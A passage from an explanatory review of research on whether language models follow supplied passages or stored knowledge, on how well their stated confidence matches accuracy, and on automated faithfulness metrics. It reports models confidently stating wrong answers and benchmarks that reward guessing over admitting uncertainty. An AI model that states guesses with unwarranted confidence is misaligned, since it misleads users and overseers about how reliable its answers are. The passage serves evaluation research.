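where x is the final-layer vector of the new token and e is the average of the final-layer vectors of the source tokens that the head attends to most (the top 10%). This is the cosine similarity between what the model wrote and what the head was attending to. The parametric knowledge score of a feed-forward layer is

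P = JSD(q_before ‖ q_after)

Here q_before and q_after are the next-token predictions read from the residual stream just before and just after that layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different they are, and is 0 if the layer changes nothing.

The first results were correlations. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in faithful replies than in hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger for "copying heads", which carry tokens forward unchanged (a correlation of 0.41). The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more when the reply was hallucinated. Sun and colleagues also found that the heads usually attended to the right part of the source, but the model lost the information afterwards. That would fit the cases where a passage in the prompt doesn't affect the reply.

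These patterns could be side effects of hallucination, so Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward layers. This changed the probability of faithful replies significantly more than disturbing other heads and layers did. The result is evidence that these parts contribute to faithful replies, but it doesn't establish that they caused the hallucinations in the original data, since a model might fail for other reasons.

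In a further experiment, the software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the later feed-forward layers for the next token whenever a combination of the two scores passed a threshold. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the resulting replies more truthful than the ordinary ones, although Sun and colleagues claim an improvement only "to a certain extent".

The scores can also flag suspect replies. Given one hallucinated and one faithful reply from Llama 2 7B, the better version of Sun and colleagues' detector would rank the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing method they tried. On a second dataset, the figures were 79% and 71%. Sun and colleagues tested the detector only on three small Llama models. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so users of commercial models can't run it.

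Yeh and Li's work on newer models fits the same account but is observational. They compared the vector at the end of the prompt with and without a passage. With a relevant passage, the two vectors were far apart in the early layers and close together in the last ones. They conclude that the later layers favour stored knowledge. For easy questions, a simpler explanation is that the last layers prepare the next word, and the answer is the same with or without the passage. However, they also report small shifts for hard questions, which is better evidence for their view.

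Models' internal vectors also contain information about the conflict itself. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* describes a probe, a small classifier that uses these vectors to predict whether a statement conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. The researchers trained it on pairs of true facts and edited versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 97% of the time on similar data and 82–88% on three other datasets. But because the conflicting statements in training were also false, the probe may partly have learned to detect statements that look false or unfamiliar. Even if the probe detects conflict, the model may not use that information.

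The researchers did show that the information is useful by marking the statements the probe had flagged and training the model to attend to them. On FaithEval, scored by word overlap with the expected answer, the model reached 74.4% with the probe, 61.7% without it and 60.3% with a probe that guessed at random. The experiment changed the whole system, so it is stronger evidence for the remedy than for any claim about how an unmodified model resolves conflicts.

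### Training on altered passages

Training on the altered passages used to detect reliance on memory can also reduce it. Longpre and colleagues added such passages to T5's training set, increasing its size by about a quarter, and labeled the substituted answers as correct. The memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 32.9% to 40.0% when the answers were unfamiliar, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a set of news questions. Accuracy fell on the training questions, where memorized answers had helped.

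*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale. Its dataset has 99,094 questions with altered passages, made from two standard question-answering sets. Software first collected 76,953 names, dates, numbers and places from Wikipedia text. For each question, it found the answer in the passage and replaced every occurrence with another of the same type and roughly similar length. It discarded defective results, such as those where the replacement was already in the original passage. About 57% of the source questions remained. Most of the rejected ones had answers that were not names, dates or numbers.

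One altered passage says the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes to Kiyomori rather than to Saint Bernadette, and a model trained on it must learn to answer "Kiyomori". Other edits are less convincing, such as a passage that says the actor David Soul is from "Amritsar, Illinois" and also mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Another example, as printed, still names the Maldives in the passage although the required answer is Sri Lanka. A check of 200 passages found no errors, but it covered only one of the two sources and tested only mechanical properties, such as whether the new name was present.

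Ju and colleagues did not train a model on the data, so the benefit of training on it is unknown. The best recent evidence on this kind of training comes from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, which compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. On single-step questions with altered passages, the original model gave the passage's answer 49.0% of the time. Context-DPO, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the passage, raised this to 76.7%, and the probe-based method raised it to 91.7%. Both methods were trained on other questions from the same benchmark. On altered passages from a different source, the original model scored 46.0%, Context-DPO 45.8% and the probe-based method 53.3%. Much of the gain seems specific to the type of passage in the training data.

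All this training makes a model more credulous, almost by definition. A memorization ratio near zero, which is the goal in these tests, means that the model almost never keeps its original answer when the passage is false. But the T5 models also answered more questions correctly from real, unaltered passages, so their reading had improved too. Teaching a model to judge passages would also require examples in which the right response is to doubt the passage. A developer could construct such examples from *Faithfulness-QA*, because it keeps each original answer alongside the substitute, but its intended training target is always the false answer.

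### Changing how the model picks each word

A developer can adjust a model's predictions as it generates text instead of retraining it. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) propose one way to do this in *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which is separate from the benchmark with made-up rules that shares its main title. In their method, the prompt determines how much the model should rely on the supplied passage. In strict mode, the prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the passage. In truth mode, it includes a warning that the passage may be misleading and a request for the factually correct answer.

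At each step, the software obtains three predictions for the next token v. The first, p_user, comes from the ordinary prompt. The second, p_ctx, comes from a prompt to follow a short excerpt of the passage, and the third, p_mem, from prompts that contain no passage at all. It combines them as

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) · (p_ctx(v) / p_mem(v))^λ

A positive λ moves the prediction towards the passage, a negative λ moves it towards stored knowledge, and λ = 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model has stored the 30 mg limit for olanzapine but is given a passage with 45 mg. The ordinary prompt gives "45" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4. The passage gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and stored knowledge gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of "45" falls from 0.6 to 0.2 with λ = −0.5 and rises to 0.9 with λ = +0.5.

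The software sets λ afresh for every token. If the passage and memory lead to much the same prediction, λ is zero. Otherwise, its sign depends on the mode and on which prediction is more confident. Strict mode starts with a 90% presumption in favour of the passage, and truth mode starts with 30%. The size of λ then shrinks if the passage gives little support to the answer, or if three differently worded prompts get inconsistent answers from memory. The software skips these steps and returns the answer from memory only when memory favours its own answer over the passage's by at least three to one and the ordinary prompt doesn't favour the passage's answer.

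These are the truth-mode results for Qwen3-32B:

| Question set | Passage | No passage | Ordinary RAG | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | False | 84.6% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| NQ-Swap | False | 70.0% | 27.0% | 71.5% |
| ConflictBank | False | 56.4% | 15.0% | 50.2% |
| KILT-NQ | True | 35.4% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| TriviaQA | True | 62.0% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| SQuAD | True | 32.4% | 90.4% | 89.8% |

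The ordinary system was given the same warning about misleading passages, so the warning alone had very little effect. The method recovered most of the lost knowledge but scored 0.6 to 4.0 points lower on true passages. Across all five models that Jin and colleagues tested, it gained 13.0 to 65.4 points on false passages and lost 0.6 to 7.2 points on true ones.

Whether the method improves overall accuracy depends on how often passages are false. For Qwen3-32B, it raises accuracy on false passages by about 48 points on average and lowers it on true ones by about 2.4, so it helps overall if more than about 5% of passages are false. The same calculation for the other four models gives thresholds between about 9% and 15%. The real thresholds are probably higher, because the sets with false passages mostly ask about facts these models know. An assistant that answers from a shop's well-kept returns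 page would lose accuracy, but one that searches unreliable websites might gain.

The method makes a model less likely to accept a passage's claims in truth mode and more likely to accept them in strict mode. Qwen2.5 14B repeated the false answers in NQ-Swap 63.0% of the time with ordinary RAG and 81.0% with the method in strict mode, as the user had requested. The method therefore lets the developer control how readily a model accepts a passage, but it doesn't make the model better at telling whether the passage is true. It relies on how confident and consistent the model's stored knowledge is, and a model can give an out-of-date answer confidently and consistently.

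*When Context Misleads* does not separately test facts that changed after training, though its true passages often supply answers that the model lacks. If a shop has just shortened its returns period, a model in truth mode could give the old one. More generally, *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that methods that make models more factual can make them less faithful to the text they are given.

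## Whether a model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy

Selective answering uses a model's confidence to decide whether the model should reply. Some methods for handling conflicts between a passage and the model's stored knowledge also use confidence to choose between the two. Both approaches work only if models tend to be more confident when they are right. Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least three things, which can differ for the same answer.

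### Three meanings of confidence

Suppose the shop's chatbot replies, "You definitely have 30 days." One measure of its confidence is the probability the model gave to those words. That probability depends on phrasing as well as facts. If the model splits probability between "30 days" and "a month", each gets a lower probability, although they mean much the same.

Another measure of confidence is the estimated chance that the answer is correct. The model can state this chance as a number, software can sample several answers and check whether they agree, or developers can train a separate predictor to estimate it.

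The third, and the only one most users see, is how sure the wording sounds. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) calls this linguistic confidence. "Obviously" raises it and "I'm not sure, but" lowers it.

A model's probabilities can be sound even when its answer is wrong and its wording is confident. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday might reasonably give each date a probability of 1/365. But to reply, it has to pick one date, which will almost certainly be wrong, and it may state that date with no sign of doubt.

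### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

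ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. The term acc(B_m) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. For example, take 100 answers in three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
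| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13. This model is overconfident, and it is most overconfident when its expressed confidence is highest.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the table got 63 of 100 answers right. If it had given 63% as its confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). It reflects both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from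 wrong ones.

### A chatbot that sounded sure of wrong answers

Mielke and colleagues, mostly at Facebook AI Research, studied BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They asked it trivia questions without giving it any source. Three people labelled each of 5,000 replies for correctness and for how sure it sounded, and the researchers kept the 4,793 on which a majority agreed.

BlenderBot was right 4.8% of the time but sounded confident in 29.45% of its replies. Only 14% of the confident replies were right. Its developers built it for engaging conversation, not trivia, and its recommended settings required at least 20 tokens per reply, so it could not reply with just "I don't know". However, it often expressed doubt in longer replies.

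The researchers then trained a predictor to estimate whether a reply was correct, using BlenderBot's internal vectors for the question and the reply. The training data covered 50,000 questions, and software graded each reply by checking whether it contained an accepted answer. The predictor's ECE was low, at 0.018, but a predictor that always returned 5% would have done about as well, because nearly all the replies were wrong.

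It is also unclear how much the internal vectors contributed. A separate language model, BERT, predicted correctness about equally well from the words alone. Some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "Who" or "Which", were harder for BlenderBot, and a predictor can learn this without access to what the chatbot has stored.

In the last step, Mielke and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot to reword an existing reply according to control tokens similar to those in CTRL. One token set how confident the new reply should sound, and another was meant to keep the answer the same. When the first token was set to confident, 88% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, compared with 57% for an earlier version that was not given the original reply. The full system used confident wording if the predictor's estimate was above 0.375 and doubtful wording otherwise. The researchers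 chose that threshold using 1,000 of the test questions and evaluated the system on the other 3,793.

The share of confident replies that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. But the number of confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, so the number of confident, correct replies fell from about 145 to 28. Most of the correct answers now sounded doubtful. Hedging alone accounts for part of the improvement. When the model always received the token for doubtful wording, a few replies still sounded confident, and 22.2% of those were correct.

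The method was meant to change only the tone, and overall accuracy barely changed (4.8% before and 5.1% after). A frogmouth is a bird, but when asked what kind of animal it is, the original chatbot described a type of amphisbaenian, a legless reptile, that lives in fresh water. The corrected one replied, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

### Newer models

Current models know far more than BlenderBot, and the best of them are fairly well calibrated on some tests. These are some of the results from *ConfidenceBench* (2026):

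| Model | Correct | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Google's and Anthropic's leading models improved markedly from one version to the next, but a human tester still had the lowest ECE. Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the highest, so a recent model is not necessarily well calibrated.

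The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 89.3% confidence while being right 97.1% of the time. The test had only 34 underlying questions. In Sánchez's harder task, where models searched a folder of financial documents, they expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

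Calibration on other difficult tasks is mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model, and the best three had ECEs of 0.12 to 0.13. However, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 at its highest confidence, so its most confident answers could be trusted. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry before it tried 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were informative but far from reliable.

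All of these tests score explicit confidence ratings. A model that gives well-calibrated ratings when asked may still sound equally sure of everything in ordinary conversation.

### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they surveyed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model more honest about its uncertainty can appear to make the model worse.

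They propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. These are the expected scores for a model with a 60% or 80% chance of being right:

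| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | 60% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so on them both models should answer. At a threshold of 0.75, only the second should answer, and at 0.9 both should abstain. The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

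Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt this practice instead of leaving it to specialized hallucination tests. If the penalty is stated, the same model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, which they call behavioral calibration. A tester can check for this by comparing accuracy across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

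### Does stating the penalty work?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern.

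The safeguard also helped when the instructions stated no penalty, but in that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The claim that it helps at every penalty is therefore based on two different procedures.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

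One objection is that a penalty gives a model an incentive but doesn't tell it how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this about the equivalent scoring rule it uses. Some evidence suggests that models have a usable signal of this likelihood. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o received no threshold but abstained more often when an estimate based on its output probabilities was low. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when that estimate was 77%.

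Another objection is that a single model may not be able to learn every threshold. An early attempt to train one seemed to confirm this, because its rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the threshold in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that failure to the training method. The method samples several replies to a question, scores each one and adjusts the model according to

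A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R is a reply's score, R̄ is the average for the group and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5 the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjustments are +1 and −1. With a threshold of 0.9 the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. The adjustments are again +1 and −1, and the larger penalty has had no effect. It can survive only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, which were rare.

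He and colleagues stopped dividing by σ. They also gradually scaled down the scores for high thresholds during training so that a few very large penalties would not dominate. Across eight benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% at the lower threshold to 81% at the higher one, still short of the 90% requested.

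The new training helped much less with obscure facts. It cut the average shortfall below the requested accuracy from 26 points to 9 on competition mathematics, but only from 39 to 38 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. The model abstained more often on those questions after the training, but the answers it still gave were mostly wrong. A dialogue model that answers from stored knowledge faces much the same task, so this result is a better guide to its likely behavior than the eight-benchmark average.

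Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. They note that the scoring treats harmless and dangerous errors alike and doesn't account for partial answers such as "sometime in autumn".

### Confidence in the passage and confidence in the fact

A chatbot's confidence is harder to interpret when it answers from a source. If its prompt includes a shop's outdated returns page, the chatbot may give "30 days" a probability of 0.99, repeat it in every sample and state it without hesitation. This confidence shows only that the page is clear, so the answer may still be wrong.

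Retrieved text can also raise confidence when it contributes nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. The ECE averaged over 0.4 for every model. To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models a passage that contained the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful ones:

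| Added passages | Stated confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| On topic but without the answer | Rose | Worse |
| Irrelevant | Rose | Worse |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | Much worse |

The rise with irrelevant passages supports Joren and colleagues' suspicion that any context makes a model more confident. The last row is arguably more worrying, because the models were given contradictory evidence but still picked one answer and expressed about as much confidence as before. Another model wrote the unhelpful passages, and the models tested were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current assistants.

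To improve calibration, Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges how useful each passage is before it answers. They report that this improved expected calibration error (ECE) by 10.9% on the type of questions used in training and by 8.0% on others. When passages contradict each other, the models learn to fall back on their stored knowledge and their confidence in it, even though that knowledge may be out of date.

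Retrieving relevant evidence can, however, greatly improve a model's judgments of confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could assign the correct level of confidence to scientific claims. It did so 48.7% of the time from stored knowledge and 89.3% with web search. The test covered confidence in claims given to the model, not in its own answers.

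### Combining the two estimates

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, estimate separately whether a claim follows from the passages and whether it is true. Their method, FRANQ, starts from a basic rule of probability:

P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) · P(true | unfaithful)

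Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that sale goods have a 14-day limit, and the passages very probably support this, so P(faithful) is 0.9. If supported claims of this kind are true 95% of the time and unsupported ones 30% of the time, the estimated probability that the claim is true is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885. If the chatbot adds that the goods must be in their original box, which the passages probably don't support, P(faithful) might be 0.1. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365. The score is low but not zero because unsupported claims are sometimes true.

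A small model called AlignScore estimates P(faithful). For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the other two terms from the probability of the claim's words. They include the passages in the prompt for the faithful case and leave them out for the unfaithful case, where the claim presumably came from stored knowledge. For short answers, they sample several replies and measure how much these disagree. These raw scores are not probabilities, so the researchers use labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each score into the share of claims that were true. They fit separate curves for faithful and unfaithful claims.

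They tested the method by using it to discard the least certain claims or answers. The scores below would be 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding the errors first. The "best rival" is whichever of the other methods did best for that model:

| Model | Long answers: best rival | Long answers: FRANQ | Short answers: best rival | Short answers: FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.223 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
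| Llama 8B | 0.138 | 0.184 | 0.532 | 0.540 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 0.477 |
| Gemma (4B for long answers, 12B for short) | 0.216 | 0.208 | 0.301 | 0.283 |

FRANQ beat the best rival in six of the eight comparisons, though mostly by a small margin. Its main advantage is consistency, since the best rival was a different method in nearly every comparison and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Every method scored low on long answers, so many false claims would still get through. The long-answer test also used only 76 questions.

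The researchers also rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible false facts. AlignScore alone then scored −0.028, slightly worse than discarding answers at random, so checking faithfulness gave no useful information about truth. FRANQ scored 0.478, and the model's confidence without the passages scored 0.412. However, the researchers got FRANQ's result by changing how it scores faithful answers, using stored knowledge to judge whether the passage could be trusted. A developer would have to suspect the documents beforehand to know to make this change. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

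*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence in the retrieval step. The method uses questions with known source documents to find a retrieval score that 90% of the correct chunks exceed, then keeps only chunks above that score. In principle, this gives a statistical guarantee that the system keeps about 90% of correct chunks. A second estimate uses the model's attention to predict whether its answer is consistent with the chunks.

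The guarantee depends on the search finding correct chunks. On a set of financial questions, the system found a trusted chunk for only 61.4% of questions, and filtering out the untrusted chunks cut the share of consistent answers from 65.3% to 49.7%. On a set of expert questions where retrieval worked well, the same filter raised that share from 53.0% to 59.5%. Neither estimate would detect an outdated page.

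## How faithfulness is scored automatically

Comparing replies with their sources by hand is slow and expensive, so many recent studies leave it to software. The methods differ in what they count, and the same reply can score 0 under one and almost 0.9 under another. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives this source:

> Customers can return sale goods within 14 days of delivery. Return postage is free. We pay refunds by card. Refunds take five working days.

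Its reply makes five claims:

| Claim in the reply | Relation to the source |
|---|---|
| Customers can return sale goods within 14 days of delivery. | Supported |
| Return postage is free. | Supported |
| We pay refunds by card. | Supported |
| Refunds take ten working days. | Contradicted |
| Goods need their original box. | Not mentioned |

If every tool worked without error, the reply would get these scores:

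| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (Knowledge F1) | 0.87 |
| Entailment classifier on the whole reply | 0 |
| Questions and answers (Q²), one question per claim | 0.6 |
| Supported claims divided by all claims | 0.6 |
| Claims not contradicted divided by all claims | 0.8 |
| Judge model with a rubric, for a three-part question | 0.33 |

### Word overlap

Knowledge F1, which Shuster and colleagues introduced, counts the words a reply shares with the text that a human writer used at the same point in the conversation. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that also appear in that text, and recall R is the share of the text's words that also appear in the reply. The score combines them:

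F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reply has 29 words and the source has 24, and they share 23. Precision is therefore 0.79, recall is 0.96 and F1 is 0.87.

Changing "ten" to "five" would correct the reply's worst error but raise the score only to 0.91. Rewriting "Return postage is free" as "Sending things back costs nothing" would lower it to 0.70, although the source still supports the claim.

Copying the source text also raises the score. A reply that repeats the source scores 100 out of 100, while the human wizards' replies in Wizard of Wikipedia averaged 35.9. BART, given the same text as the wizards, scored 61.2. In the film conversations of CMU-DoG, human replies averaged 5.2, less than the 6.8 BART scored without any source.

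Knowledge F1 takes very little computation and is still useful for rough comparisons. For example, it rose from 17.7 to 26.0 when Shuster and colleagues added retrieval to BART. But it needs a dataset that records which text each person used, so a developer can't apply it directly to a live chatbot.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a small model that takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) scored whole dialogue replies this way as a baseline, giving 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither.

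The example reply should score 0 because it gets the refund time wrong. Without the sentence with that error, it should score 0.5, because the source doesn't mention a box. The three supported claims don't raise the score in either case, and the score doesn't show which claim caused the problem. A friendly remark that the source can't entail could also reduce a good reply to 0.5.

Entailment classifiers can also misjudge very short answers. When *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared models' final answers with the reasoning that preceded them, a classifier often returned "no entailment" even when the answer fitted the reasoning. The paper still used the classifier for another check, where its results largely agreed with those of a large judge model that was too slow and expensive to run at scale.

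### Questions and answers

Honovich and colleagues' own method, Q², turns the reply into questions. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, such as "ten working days". For each phrase, a small language model writes a question that the phrase would answer, such as "How long do refunds take?" A second model then answers the question from the source. In this example, it should answer "five working days", but it can also return a result of no answer if the source doesn't contain one.

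If the two answers match exactly, the question scores 1. If not, an entailment classifier compares them, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". Entailment scores 1, and a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. If the classifier finds neither entailment nor contradiction, the score is the word overlap between the two answers. The reply's score is the average over its questions. With one question per claim, the example's questions score 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the reply scores 0.6.

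Q² discards a question if the second model can't recover the original phrase from the reply itself, which removes many badly written questions. It also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, so a remark like "I love him too!" doesn't lower the score. If no questions are left, Q² uses the entailment score for the whole reply.

A sentence with more noun phrases gets more weight. The first sentence of the example has four, and if it produced four questions while the others produced one each, the score would rise to 0.75. Q² can also miss errors outside the noun phrases. In one of Honovich and colleagues' examples, a reply calls coffee "very acidic", but the source calls it slightly acidic. The question is "What is very acidic?", and if the model overlooks "very", it will answer "coffee" and the reply will get the highest score.

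The method runs several models for every phrase, so it takes more computation than a single classifier. The models are small, though, and a developer can run them without paying for a commercial service.

### Counting supported claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, give the whole task to a general language model. One prompt tells it to turn each sentence of the reply into one or more short statements. A second prompt tells it to decide whether the source supports each statement, with a brief explanation before each verdict. The score is

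F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the source supports. For the example, F = 3/5 = 0.6.

The result depends on how the model splits the reply. If it merged the claims about paying by card and taking ten working days into one statement, only two of the four statements would be supported, and the score would be 0.5. Every statement also has the same weight, so an error in a drug dose lowers the score no more than an error in a publication date.

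RAGAS is also poorly suited to scoring replies that rightly admit ignorance. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) used it to score 20 replies to questions that the supplied text often covered only in part. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, along with advice and sums calculated from figures in the text.

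Long sources make checking harder because the support for one claim may be spread across several places. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that says verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives the seven days. The paper's system first checks each claim against short overlapping excerpts, which helps it detect contradictions. It then checks the claim against the full text, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. In the example, no two-sentence excerpt supports the claim, but the full text does.

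RT4CHART labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or "baseless", and returns the sentences it based the label on. A reply fails if any claim is contradicted or baseless, so the shop's reply would fail.

Counting claims costs little with an inexpensive judge model. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, paid about $11, or less than a cent per answer, to have GPT-4o mini write 1,500 answers and score each on four measures, including faithfulness.

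### Supported, or just not contradicted

The testing tool DeepEval also divides a reply into claims, but it counts every claim that does not contradict the source as "truthful", according to its documentation, *Faithfulness*. The claim about the original box therefore counts in the reply's favor, and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The sample code sets a pass mark of 0.7, so the shop's reply would pass under this definition but fail under the one in RAGAS.

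A developer could easily miss the difference because the FAQ on the same documentation page says that a true claim absent from the retrieved text "still counts as unfaithful", which doesn't match the definition higher up. DeepEval has an option to stop counting ambiguous claims as faithful, but it is off by default.

Most other definitions require support, including those in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* and LatticeFlow's *RAG Faithfulness*, though LatticeFlow gives half a point for partial support. If the two refund claims were merged and the judge found the result partly supported, the reply would score 2.5/4, or about 0.63. LatticeFlow also checks whether unsupported claims are true. The claim that the shop requires the original box would count as "self-knowledge" if true and "hallucination" if false.

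DeepEval now offers a faster mode in which a specialized model answers three questions about the whole reply: whether the source supports every claim, whether it contradicts none of them, and how much of the reply it supports overall. The first answer counts twice as much as each of the others. For the example, correct answers would be 0, 0 and perhaps 0.6, which gives (2 × 0 + 0 + 0.6)/4 = 0.15. DeepEval could therefore rate the same reply at 0.8 or 0.15, depending on a setting.

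### A judge model with a rubric

The simplest way to use a judge model is to describe faithfulness and ask for a score from 0 to 10. Es and colleagues used this as a baseline and found that it matched human preferences less often than counting claims did. The score also depends on how severely the judge model rates each error.

A rubric sets out those decisions in advance. Mohammadi's rubric is for questions with three parts, some of which the source doesn't cover. For a covered part, the judge decides whether the model answered from the source, answered but added an unsupported claim, or failed to answer. For an uncovered part, it decides whether the model made a claim anyway. The judge marks safety refusals separately, because otherwise a model that refused more would look more careful.

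Under the rubric, an added claim counts as an error even if it is true or hedged. For example, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still makes a claim. Advice is acceptable unless it states a fact. Overstating the source, such as by changing "most" to "all", is also an error.

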